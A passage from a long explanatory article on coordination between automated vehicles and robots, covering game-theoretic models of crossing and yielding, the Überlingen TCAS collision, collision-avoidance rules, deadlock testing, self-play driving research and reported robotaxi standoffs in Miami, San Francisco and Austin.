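The crossing game is easier, because only one car needs to be certain that the other will wait. Suppose both cars wait by default, and B sends the message "You may go, and I will wait until 12:00:20". B keeps this promise whether or not the message arrives. If it arrives, A can go at once as long as it clears the junction by 12:00:20, even though B doesn't know whether A heard. If the message is lost, both cars wait until the time is up, so they are delayed but don't collide, and B can then send another.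 The cars still need clocks that agree closely and a way to decide which of them makes the offer.

Dresner and Stone's booking system uses the same principle. The sender of each message acts on the more cautious assumption about whether it arrived. A car that has sent a request acts as if the manager didn't receive it, and stays out. A manager that has sent a confirmation acts as if the car did receive it, and keeps the tiles free. If the confirmation fails to arrive, the tiles stay empty briefly and the car has to send another request. No protocol can guarantee that a car gets through by a certain time if every message might fail, so the limit on common knowledge affects progress but not safety.

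### Two instructions at once: the Überlingen collision

All of this assumes that the agents follow the same signal. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because their crews followed different signals. A Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control, where one controller was working while his colleague rested.

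Both aircraft also carried TCAS, an onboard system that tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. It first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. As in the crossing game, the two aircraft have to do different things, so their TCAS units coordinate by radio to give opposite instructions. If both units initially select the same direction, their transponder addresses break the tie.

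The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

- **21:34:42.** TCAS warns both crews of traffic.
- **21:34:49.** The controller, who has noticed the conflict too late, tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.
- **21:34:56.** TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. In the same second, the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend. The copilot points out that TCAS is telling them to climb, and the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down.
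- **21:35:03.** The controller repeats his instruction. He also reports the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, although it is on the left.
- **21:35:10.** TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew complies.
- **21:35:19.** The Boeing's crew reports to Zurich that it is descending on a TCAS instruction.
- **21:35:24.** TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. It continues to descend.
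- **21:35:32.** The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board die.

The joint-safety test identifies the fault. Each crew could follow either TCAS or the controller, who had given the Boeing no new instruction.

| | Tupolev follows TCAS | Tupolev follows controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing follows TCAS** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends | Both descend |
| **Boeing follows controller** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing stays level | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level |

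In three of the four combinations the aircraft move apart vertically, though the controller's late instruction might not have separated them by enough. In the fourth, which is what happened, both aircraft descend. If both crews had followed TCAS, or both had followed the controller, they would at least not have descended together.

The rules did not clearly exclude the fourth combination. BFU found that the international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. Albright (2012) writes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, an account on a pilot's website, that under US rules pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. He also describes an earlier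 warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. By his account, they missed each other by 35 feet, and only because the pilots saw each other.

BFU concluded, as quoted by FlightGlobal, that TCAS was designed for only one procedure: following the resolution advisory, even if that means departing from a controller's instructions. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended its procedures to require this. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory, although they may depart from one that would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

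An automated car needs a similar order of precedence, because it may receive a green light, a booking, a warning from another car and a contrary reading from its own sensors within the same second. In Dresner and Stone's cars, the booking takes precedence over what the car senses in the junction until the emergency message arrives, and then the sensors do. Every car has to use the same order, or two cars could receive identical signals and act on different ones.

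A clear order does not help if one crew ignores it, so engineers also changed TCAS itself. Version 7.1 is better at detecting when an aircraft is moving against its advisory, and can then reverse the instruction to the other aircraft. European rules have required this version on airliners since December 2015.

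## Settle it during the encounter: moving in turn, reading intentions and backing off

Two drivers with no traffic light, no radio link and no rule that fits their case can still respond to each other's movements. If one car speeds up, brakes or edges over the line, the other driver learns something about what it will do next. Sometimes the movement also leaves the other driver only one sensible thing to do.

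### When one car visibly moves first

Suppose that A chooses first in the crossing game, and that B sees A's choice before making its own. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first:

- If A has gone, B gets −1 by waiting and −100 by going, so B waits.
- If A has waited, B gets 0 by going and −2 by waiting, so B goes.
- A can foresee both replies. Going will give it 0 and waiting will give it −1, so A goes.

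The only remaining outcome is that A goes and B waits. B could try to change this by announcing that it will go whatever A does. If A believed this, it would wait, and the two plans would form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because once A is in the junction, B would lose 99 more by going than by waiting.

B's threat becomes credible if B can no longer stop, but then B is the one that has moved first. *arusha perpetual chicken an unlikely iterated game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about traffic in Arusha, Tanzania, describes drivers who accelerate until everyone can see that they can no longer stop, so the slower driver has to swerve.

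Speed helps because a faster car commits earlier. With braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop and one travelling at 15 m/s needs about 28 m. If both are due at the junction at the same moment, the faster car becomes unable to stop before the junction about 1.9 seconds before arrival, and the slower one 1.25 seconds before. The slower driver has about 0.6 seconds to notice and react. If that is too short, neither car can stop and they crash.

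*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of how automated vehicles share information and plan together, recommends choosing the model to fit the encounter. Nash equilibrium suits simultaneous negotiation, while a leader-follower model (a Stackelberg game) suits encounters where it is clear who commits first. When the order is unclear, each car must still decide whether to lead by going or follow by waiting, as in the crossing game, and the cars crash if both lead or deadlock if both follow. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) adds that planners built on a leader-follower model can make the leader too aggressive. Leaders could avoid confusion by announcing their plans, but people and robots may struggle to explain their plans to one another.

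A follower that isn't told the leader's strategy has to learn it from the leader's actions. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader that meets the same follower repeatedly and chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. The leader may do worse than if the follower knew those probabilities. The paper proves an upper limit on this loss that depends on the number of encounters and on how random the leader's behaviour is. This is a reason to lead predictably. In the crossing game, B should wait for a car that goes 3% of the time and go against one that goes 1% of the time, but it would need a great many encounters to tell them apart. It would need only a few to recognise a car that always goes.

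### Sequential chicken

As the cars approach, both usually keep adjusting their speed, so neither commits to a move first. Each adjustment changes what the other car should do. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model this as sequential chicken, a series of simultaneous choices.

Two road users, X and Y, each a car or a pedestrian, approach the point where their paths cross. Each path is a row of squares, and in every turn both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. They can slow down but cannot stop or steer aside, and they learn about each other only from their positions. Each receives a small penalty for every turn of travel, and both receive a much larger one if they collide.

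If Y is *y* squares from the crossing point and X is *x* squares away, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

| | X slow | X fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Y slow** | *y* − 1, *x* − 1 | *y* − 1, *x* − 2 |
| **Y fast** | *y* − 2, *x* − 1 | *y* − 2, *x* − 2 |

The value of each new position is the average payoff the players can expect from there. Both always move forward, so the game must end. A computer can therefore work backwards from the final positions, solving one small game for each position.

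Many of these small games have several equilibria, and the program has to choose one. Fox and colleagues choose with a procedure they call meta-strategy convergence. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, explains that the procedure discards, where it can, equilibria that are worse for the players or treat them unequally, and mixes the rest in equal shares. Each player then responds repeatedly to the other's past play until the strategies settle. The argument is that two rational players would reach the same result without communicating. If two identical players are tied, the outcome is decided by chance.

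A simpler version can be solved by hand. Suppose two tied cars have a fixed number of turns before they reach the crossing point. If exactly one yields in a turn, it loses 1, the other loses nothing, and the tie ends. If both yield, each loses 1 and the tie continues. If neither yields, the tie also continues. If the tie lasts through the final turn, they crash and each loses 100. Let *L* be each car's average further loss if the tie continues after the current turn. In the equilibrium where both cars use the same strategy, each yields with probability (*L* − 1)/(2*L*), and its average loss from the current turn on is (*L* + 1)/2.

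| Turns left | Chance that each car yields | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 25.8 |
| 3 | 48.1% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 43.0% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The cars are unlikely to yield at a distance and become more likely to as they get closer, as in the full model. They crash in 3.2% of encounters if they start with five turns left, and in 0.4% if they start with ten. Adding more turns hardly helps, and the crash rate never falls below about 0.35%, because the cars use the extra turns to hold out longer. Even with ten turns, the average loss is slightly more than 1, which is what a car loses by yielding immediately to a car that goes.

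Courtesy does not remove the danger in this model, because when both cars slow down, neither gets ahead. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) say in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones for this reason. Real cars can stop, so many of these crashes would be deadlocks instead. Fox and colleagues limit their result to encounters in which position is the only signal of intent, and suggest using other signals to reduce the risk.

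### What happens to a car that always yields

A cautious designer could avoid the lottery by making the car always yield, but in sequential chicken a road user who knows this has no reason to slow down, so the car never goes first. Camara, Romano and colleagues report a similar pattern with an automated minibus that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that it stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, some just for fun.

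The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball explains why people don't treat human drivers this way. According to a UC Santa Cruz article about his argument, pedestrians know that drivers seldom want to hit them, but that a driver may be distracted or drunk. With the payoffs of the crossing game, a pedestrian does better to wait if the chance that the car will keep going exceeds 2 in 101. If the car is certain to stop, the pedestrian no longer has this reason to wait.

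Jason Thompson and Gemma Read made the same prediction in the University of Melbourne's *Nothing to fear?*, but with the payoffs in their example, the human driver would do best to go even with a pedestrian in the way. *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a post on an economics blog, points this out and corrects the payoffs. In the corrected game, whoever goes alone gets 3 and the one who lets the other pass gets 1. If both stay, both get 0. If both go, the driver gets −3 and the pedestrian −5. This game has the usual two equilibria, and the prediction still holds, since a pedestrian who is sure that the car will stay gets 3 by going and 0 by staying.

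In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) conclude from sequential chicken that if a car can only yield or drive on, it must sometimes drive on, and in a small share of those cases it will hit somebody. They reject this as a design because a programmer who planned such collisions might be guilty of premeditated killing. They argue that the car could instead use a milder penalty more often.

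The crossing game shows how much more often a car must refuse to yield when the pedestrian has less to lose. Suppose that a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that doesn't yield loses *L* instead of 100. Waiting is then the better choice only if the car refuses to yield with a probability above 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 9, the car must refuse in more than 20% of encounters, and if *L* is 5, in more than a third. If *L* is 1 or less, waiting is never the better choice, however often the car refuses. A determined pedestrian may lose less than 1 from a blast of the horn.

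Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water, but they have mainly studied what happens when a car enters a person's space. They distinguish three zones in front of a moving car. Very close to it, nobody can prevent a collision. Far away, the pedestrian can still get clear without help. In between, the car can brake in time but the pedestrian cannot get out of the way, and so has to trust the car. The inner and outer limits of this trust zone are

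*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) and *vs* + *wv*/*u*

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the pedestrian's reaction time, *w* the width of the car and *u* the pedestrian's speed. For a car 2 m wide at 5 m/s, a pedestrian walking at 1.1 m/s, friction of 0.7 and reaction times of one second, the zone stretches from 6.8 m to 14.1 m. When the car moves at walking speed, the zone nearly matches the distance that people keep from strangers in conversation, which the anthropologist Edward Hall measured as 1.2 to 3.6 m.

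A car could therefore drive on into this zone to make people uneasy, and still brake for anyone who stays put. This is much better than a planned collision, but it is safe only if the brakes work and the pedestrian doesn't stumble forward. It also stops working once people discover that the car always brakes in the end. Camara and Fox think it is unclear whether inflicting even small penalties on the public is legal. The UK Law Commission discussed their model in its work on automated vehicles.

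The law can penalise pedestrians for stepping out, however the car behaves. If a car always stops, a pedestrian who steps out avoids a loss of 2, so a fine deters stepping out if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is above 2. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen in China has used face recognition to fine jaywalkers. That requires surveillance of everyone who crosses the road, which many cities would not accept. According to the economics blog, road rules and social norms already settle most of these encounters, with cars waiting at marked crossings and pedestrians waiting elsewhere. A car that always yields is obeying the law where the pedestrian has priority.

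Reputation matters too. Every car in a fleet runs the same program, so a pedestrian who has stepped in front of one knows what the others will do. A company that makes its cars a little firmer in one encounter may therefore gain in later ones. Some people might prefer the gentler cars. Thompson and Read expected gridlock for the vehicles, but they also expected pedestrians to regain a long-lost freedom to walk across streets.

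How strong a penalty must be depends on how people weigh lost time against a crash, which is hard to measure in a laboratory. Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs of people walk towards each other on a floor marked with squares, using hidden cards to choose whether to move one square or two. The model fitted well if it treated 11% of the choices as random, but it implied that a collision was only as bad as losing two thirds of a turn. This was probably because the participants treated the exercise as a contest and bumping into a colleague did no harm. Camara and Fox report that in virtual reality, with a simulated car coming at them, people cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

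### Reading which equilibrium the other has chosen

A car can adapt to what the other driver does instead of insisting or always giving way. It starts with a probability for each equilibrium the other driver may have in mind and updates these probabilities as the other car moves.

Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to go first or to yield. Half a second later, B should be travelling at 10 m/s if it means to go first and at 9 m/s if it means to yield. A measures 9.2 m/s. If its measurement errors follow a bell-shaped distribution with a typical error of 0.5 m/s, this reading is 3.3 times as likely if B is yielding, so the probability that B is yielding rises from 50% to 77%. After another half second, the expected speeds are 10 and 8 m/s, and A measures 8.3 m/s. This reading is 270 times as likely if B is yielding, so the probability rises to 99.9%.

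In the crossing game, A should go only if the probability that B will yield is above 99/101, or about 98%. After the first reading, B was most likely to yield, but the probability was still too low for A to go. After the second, going is the better choice, but the remaining risk of one in a thousand would be far too high for a real car. A would then need further readings or the ability to stop after starting to go.

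Peters and colleagues built a planner on this idea for a robot that moves among people. Each player wants to reach a goal with little effort, at low speed and without collisions. The planner looks for local Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by a small change of strategy, since finding equilibria that also withstand large changes usually takes too much computation. It works as follows:

1. It picks many random starting strategies and improves each until it settles into an equilibrium. With three players it uses 50 of them.
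2. Every tenth of a second, it compares the players' actual positions with those that each equilibrium predicted.
3. It gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well, and merges any that have become the same.
4. The robot plays its own part in the equilibrium with the most weight.

With two players whose paths crossed, the planner found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing, and the player that went first did slightly better on its objective. With three players it found eight kinds. Six matched the possible passing orders. In the other two, all three players curved around one another like cars on a roundabout, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the players did best in these two.

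Peters and colleagues then ran 100 simulations with three players and compared the planner with one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. The new planner was much better at predicting the middle of the encounter, when the players settle who passes first. All three players, including the two simulated people, also did better by their own objectives. The planner could update an equilibrium in under 2 milliseconds, fast enough to run live. With five players the robot benefited more, but each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, much too long for a car that has to decide several times a second.

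The simulated people in these tests chose their movements with the same model that the robot used to predict them, so the tests do not show how well it would predict real people. The planner also cannot recognise an equilibrium that none of its random starts reached. More importantly, Peters and colleagues assume that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot only has to find out which one. If both agents run this planner, each looks for a choice that the other has not yet made. They may settle on an equilibrium because of a chance difference in their movements, or both may keep adapting, like two followers.

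In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), robots that carried out fixed plans from different equilibria collided in most of the cases tested. Robots that replan as they go would have more chances to avoid colliding. *MultiNash-PF* (2024), which also tracks several equilibria at once, needed up to 50% less computing time than the methods it was compared with. Its developers also used it to resolve conflicts between a robot and real people.

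*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows how two planners that work separately can mispredict each other. In a chase, the pursuer calculated an equilibrium in which the fugitive turned right at the edge of the field, while the fugitive calculated one in which it turned left. The paper proposes that each agent repeat the calculation several times, so that it considers different equilibria instead of relying on the first one it finds. This makes surprises less harmful, but the agents still have to settle on one equilibrium.

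*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) deals with that last step. Two vehicles on a grid can each move in four directions or wait. At each position, the method permits every Nash equilibrium, and the vehicles settle on one through opinion dynamics, in which each vehicle's leaning shifts in response to the other's. The method succeeded in all 20 trials, which is encouraging, but 20 successes would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 10%. Each vehicle also knew the other's goal, which a driver at a junction often has to guess.

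### The frozen robot

A robot can also get stuck because it predicts people's movements without considering how they will respond to its own. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Yet Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists.

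Trautman and Krause found that a robot's failure to find a way through a crowd has little to do with uncertainty, even though a planner that is unsure where people will be in five seconds has to keep clear of a large area. Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide, and the robot and each person are half a metre wide. The people are evenly spaced, which leaves four gaps of 37.5 cm. Even if the robot knows their positions to the millimetre and predicts that all three will walk straight on, it finds no way through. If one of the people next to a wall moves 15 cm towards the middle, the robot can pass.

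People constantly make such small adjustments for one another. The remedy is therefore to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's, so that the planner can consider paths on which the robot and the people each make some room. Such a path is again only conditionally safe, because it depends on the people moving. If two robots each plan on the other making all the room, they behave like two leaders. A robot must still be able to stop when nobody moves aside.

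Camara and Fox also use the term "freezing robot problem" for a car that pedestrians exploit, but this problem needs a different solution. A planner that predicts people will make room will be wrong about pedestrians who have learned that the car always stops.

### Sharing the effort of avoiding each other

Reciprocal collision avoidance specifies how much room each agent must make. It builds on the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would make an agent collide with another within a certain time if the other kept its present velocity. The obvious rule is to choose a velocity outside this set. When two agents follow that rule, each turns far enough to avoid the collision even if the other does nothing. A moment later, each sees that the other has turned, so its original course looks safe again and it turns back. This puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

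Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha proposed a way to stop this in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), in which each robot makes half of the correction. A later version, known as ORCA, turns this into an exact rule:

1. Each robot calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within the chosen time.
2. Each must change its own velocity by at least half that amount, in opposite directions.
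3. Of the velocities that satisfy this condition for all its neighbours, it chooses the one closest to the velocity it wants.

Suppose two round robots with a radius of 30 cm approach each other at 1 m/s each. They are 6 m apart and their paths are offset by 20 cm, but they need 60 cm between their centres to pass. Their relative velocity must change by about 13 cm/s sideways, so each robot moves sideways at about 7 cm/s. The rule passes the joint-safety test for two robots because each contributes at least half of the required change, so any velocity permitted to one is safe with any velocity permitted to the other.

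The guarantee requires both robots to choose the same side for passing. Here the 20 cm offset determines the side, but if they meet exactly head-on, a correction to either side is equally small. Sensor errors could then make one robot detect a slight offset to the left while the other detects one to the right. Both would move towards the same wall and then back together, like two people dodging from side to side in a corridor.

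Robots can also jam. In a dense crowd, the conditions from different neighbours may rule out every velocity, so the robot can only pick the one that violates them least. At a doorway, two robots that arrive together may each slow down for the other until both have stopped. Sharing the effort equally suits the passing game but not the crossing game, because two cars due at a junction at the same moment will still arrive together if both slow down by the same amount.

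A person or car that does not follow the rule may do nothing to avoid the robot. The robot then makes only half of the necessary correction at first, and half of the remaining correction at the next step. It can still avoid a collision if it recalculates often and has enough space, but it will turn later and more sharply than a robot that assumed no help.

### Trying at random and taking it back

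If two cars have come to a complete stop and nothing distinguishes them, chance can still separate them. In random back-off, each waiting car tries to go with probability *p* in every round. Suppose first that a car cannot stop once it has started, as in the repeated lottery of the crossing game. In each round, both cars stay with probability (1 − *p*)² and both go with probability *p*². The wait therefore ends in a given round with probability *p*(2 − *p*), and the chance that it ends in a crash is

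*p*² / (*p*(2 − *p*)) = *p*/(2 − *p*)

The expected wait is 1/(*p*(2 − *p*)) rounds.

| *p* | Chance of ending in a crash | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.3 rounds |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50 rounds |
| 0.000002 | 1 in a million | 250,000 rounds |

No choice of *p* makes this lottery acceptable, because each tenfold reduction in crashes makes the wait about ten times as long. If each round lasted one second, cars that crashed in only one encounter in a million would wait almost three days on average.

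The calculation changes if a car can take back its first move. Suppose each car creeps forward a little, watches the other, and drives on only if the other has stayed where it is. If both creep, both stop and draw again, so a clash only delays them and *p* no longer needs to be small. For two cars, the best value is one half, and one of them gets away after two rounds on average. For four cars at a junction that holds only one, the best value is one quarter, and the first car gets away after 2.4 rounds on average.

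Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers could choose at random for the same reason, since a philosopher can always put a chopstick back. Computers on early Ethernet networks shared a cable in a similar way. If two transmitted at once, both stopped and tried again after a random delay, drawn from a longer range after each clash. The longer range let the method adapt when a computer did not know how many others were competing.

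On the road, the designer has to make sure that a car that starts to move can still stop before it reaches the other car's path. A car that creeps at 1 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 63 cm to stop, so it must begin to stop at least that far from the path, and farther if the road is slippery. If each car waits for a random time of up to 5 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to detect that the other has moved, both will start before either detects the other's movement in about 12% of attempts. In those cases, both must still be creeping and have room to stop when they detect each other.

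Two cars with the same back-off program share the delays fairly. But a driver who never backs off will go first every time against a car that does, so a car that creeps and retreats can be exploited in the same way as one that always yields.

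## Find the failure in tests and on the road

A car that backs off for every impatient driver can pass an ordinary safety test, because it never hits anybody. Tests that count only collisions miss most coordination failures. Engineers also have to record whether each car got through, how long it took and which car gave way.

### What to measure

Coordination failure takes several forms, and each needs its own measurement.

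| Failure | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Two cars enter the same space together | Any contact, and the time between one car leaving the shared space and the next entering it |
| Deadlock | Each car waits for another | A ring of stationary cars, each blocked by the next |
| Endless mutual adjustment | The cars keep moving but never get past each other | Distance driven compared with distance gained |
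| One side always gives way | The same car or company loses every close encounter | How often each goes first when neither has an advantage |

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects deadlock using only the cars' recorded movements. For each pair of cars, A and B, the program checks whether A has stayed almost still, for instance below 0.01 m/s, for a set time. If so, it predicts A's path from how A was moving just before it stopped, and predicts B's path in the same way. If the paths overlap in both space and time, the program draws an arrow from A to B to show that A is waiting for B. It counts a ring of arrows as a deadlock.

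Such a program can only guess what a car intended. It also misses cars that are stuck but still creeping, so mutual adjustment needs a separate check. For example, a car that rolls two metres forward and two metres back three times has driven 12 m but is back where it started.

The engineer can test whether one side always gives way by staging evenly matched encounters and swapping the cars' positions halfway through. If each car were equally likely to go first, one of them would do so in 15 or more of 20 encounters only about 4% of the time. A lopsided result is not a fault if a priority rule explains it. If no rule does, other drivers may learn to exploit the car that yields.

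### A test plan

Engineers should first run each system through the test scenes without another automated car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 scenarios in a simulated driving test. Among other faults, the system failed to recognise that pedestrians meant to cross where there was no marked crossing. If a car running this system hits a pedestrian, engineers should suspect that weakness before they blame poor coordination between cars.

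The tests for coordination can then cover five conditions:

- **Symmetric arrivals.** Cars reach the junction at the same speed and from the same distance. The engineer then gives one car a lead smaller than the sensors' error, and repeats the test with two, three and four arms occupied, since some rings appear only with four.
- **Missing or contradictory priority.** The traffic lights are dark, a police officer waves a car through a red light, or debris blocks one side of the road.
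- **Copies of one system.** Every car runs the same software.
- **Different makers' systems.** Each system meets every other, including older versions still on the road.
- **Mixed traffic.** People drive some of the vehicles and can respond to what the automated cars do.

Systems from three makers form six pairs, including each system paired with a copy of itself, and systems from four makers form ten. If three cars meet, systems from three makers already form ten combinations. When a maker updates its software, testers must repeat the tests for every combination that includes that maker's system.

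Random traffic rarely produces the situations that lead to deadlock, so Cheng and colleagues search for them. Their program changes a car's route or starting time, runs the scene in a simulator and keeps the change if it brings the cars closer to needing the same space at the same time. All the cars under test run the same system, either Roach, which uses a neural network to choose the controls, or OpenCDA, which is built from separate modules and lets cars communicate. The search found 188.2 deadlock scenarios in total, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative method (both figures are probably averages over repeated runs). These numbers measure how well the search finds deadlocks, and are little guide to how often the two systems would deadlock in ordinary traffic.

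Engineers can also give the cars incompatible roles on purpose, because testing only a leader with a follower won't show what happens when that assignment is wrong. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) plans one test in which two vehicles start from rest, both as leaders, and another that pairs a leader with a car that plays a Nash equilibrium. It also plans tests with a partner that drives at a steady 0.4 m/s whatever the other car does, and with one that brakes unexpectedly.

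The number of runs matters as much as their variety. If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a given kind of tie leads to failure less than once in a thousand runs, they therefore need about 3,000 runs of it without a failure.

### Why passing with copies is not enough

Like the Hanabi agents, a driving program that has only driven with copies of itself may rely on conventions that unfamiliar drivers don't follow. Recent driving simulations show this problem of zero-shot coordination on a modest scale.

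In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving programs through self-play. A program earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers also penalized some versions for departing from a model of human driving, which they had built from a small amount of recorded traffic. They tested the programs in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, first with copies of the same program in every vehicle and then among recorded human road users.

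| Human driving data used | Collisions with copies | Collisions among recorded humans | Of these, the program's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The figures are percentages of scenes. The program without human data did worse among recorded humans than among copies of itself, and adding 30 minutes of human data cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds. The recorded humans follow their original paths even if that means hitting the test car from behind, so the last column is the fairest comparison.

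A larger drawback of recordings is that a recorded driver never waits for the test car or changes plans, so it behaves like a leader that has already committed. Testing against recordings can reveal a car that relies on others to make room, but it can't produce a standoff in which each driver responds to the other. A standoff test needs live partners and scenes much longer than nine seconds.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among the likely reasons its driving programs fell short of an earlier self-play system on wider benchmarks. Ignoring stop signs was another. The same programs got through junctions without collisions in scenes built to test this. They were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads.

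Not every self-play system has this weakness. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired programs from separate training runs and reports that the gains from its method, NOMAD, persisted. This is good evidence that separate runs don't always develop conventions that other runs don't share. But these runs differed only in their random starting points, while two companies' systems also differ in sensors, maps, objectives and legal advice.

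*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had learned opposite conventions for making way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned to move right, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as under the Indian rules used in the study. Both received text descriptions of the same simulated two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up behind. They failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, often because they chose different sides. The models are old and the setup made failure very likely, so the failure rate can't be applied to today's cars. The experiment is still a useful template for testing, because each model could have passed on its own or with a copy of itself.

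### Two Waymo cars in Miami Beach

Standoffs between robotaxis have also occurred in public. In 2026, Miami New Times described a 21-second video, shared online by ABC News, of two driverless Waymo cars stopped at a junction near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach. Traffic built up behind one of them. The standoff ended when one of the cars turned right. The newspaper could not establish when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

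The person filming guessed that the cars couldn't work out who should go. A tie between two copies of the same program might well look like this, and a random delay, a time limit or a remote operator could have ended it. But one car could also have been waiting for something the video doesn't show. A single Waymo car can get stuck too, as one did in early January on the nearby MacArthur Causeway, where it held up at least a dozen vehicles.

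A case in San Francisco in December 2025 has a clearer cause. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes two Waymo cars stopped nose to nose in a dead-end street, with a third stopped nearby. Waymo acknowledged that the two had bumped slightly while making multi-point turns. A worker opened the door of one, which then backed away and let another leave. The collision seems to have come first, so the cars may have blocked the street only because they stop after a crash. The coordination failure to investigate is the bump between two cars from the same company.

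### Three companies' cars in an Austin street

In October 2026, bystanders in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis blocking one another in a narrow street: a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and one from Amazon's Zoox. The US radio station 610 KONA, in *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, gives the date as 25 October and mentions extra taxi traffic for a Formula 1 race. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way showdown on film. He argues that cars trained to cope with human drivers now meet other robotaxis, which are unpredictable in a different way.

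The fullest description is in World Journal's *誰會讓路*, a Chinese-language news report. Parked cars lined both sides of the street. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, but the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo had taken the middle of the road when the Zoox arrived from the opposite direction. The Zoox backed up a little at a time until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo kept edging towards it, although there appeared to be space to pass. The video ends before the cars get free.

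Other accounts differ. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news site, reports that the Cybercab reversed to make room, and attributes the standoff to the companies' inability to negotiate across their systems. None of these reports quotes an explanation from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

If World Journal's account is right, the Zoox was giving way and the Waymo was going, which is one of the safe combinations in the crossing game, so the cars were not simply tied. They failed to carry it out because the Zoox ran out of road and the Waymo did not steer through the gap. One online commenter suggested that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its rear and treated it as a car driving away ahead. Such a perception error would fit the Waymo's movements, and the Zoox's boxy shape makes it plausible, but the movements would also fit a planner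 that calculated the gap was too narrow. The deadlock test in *STCLocker* might have missed the encounter while the two cars were still creeping.

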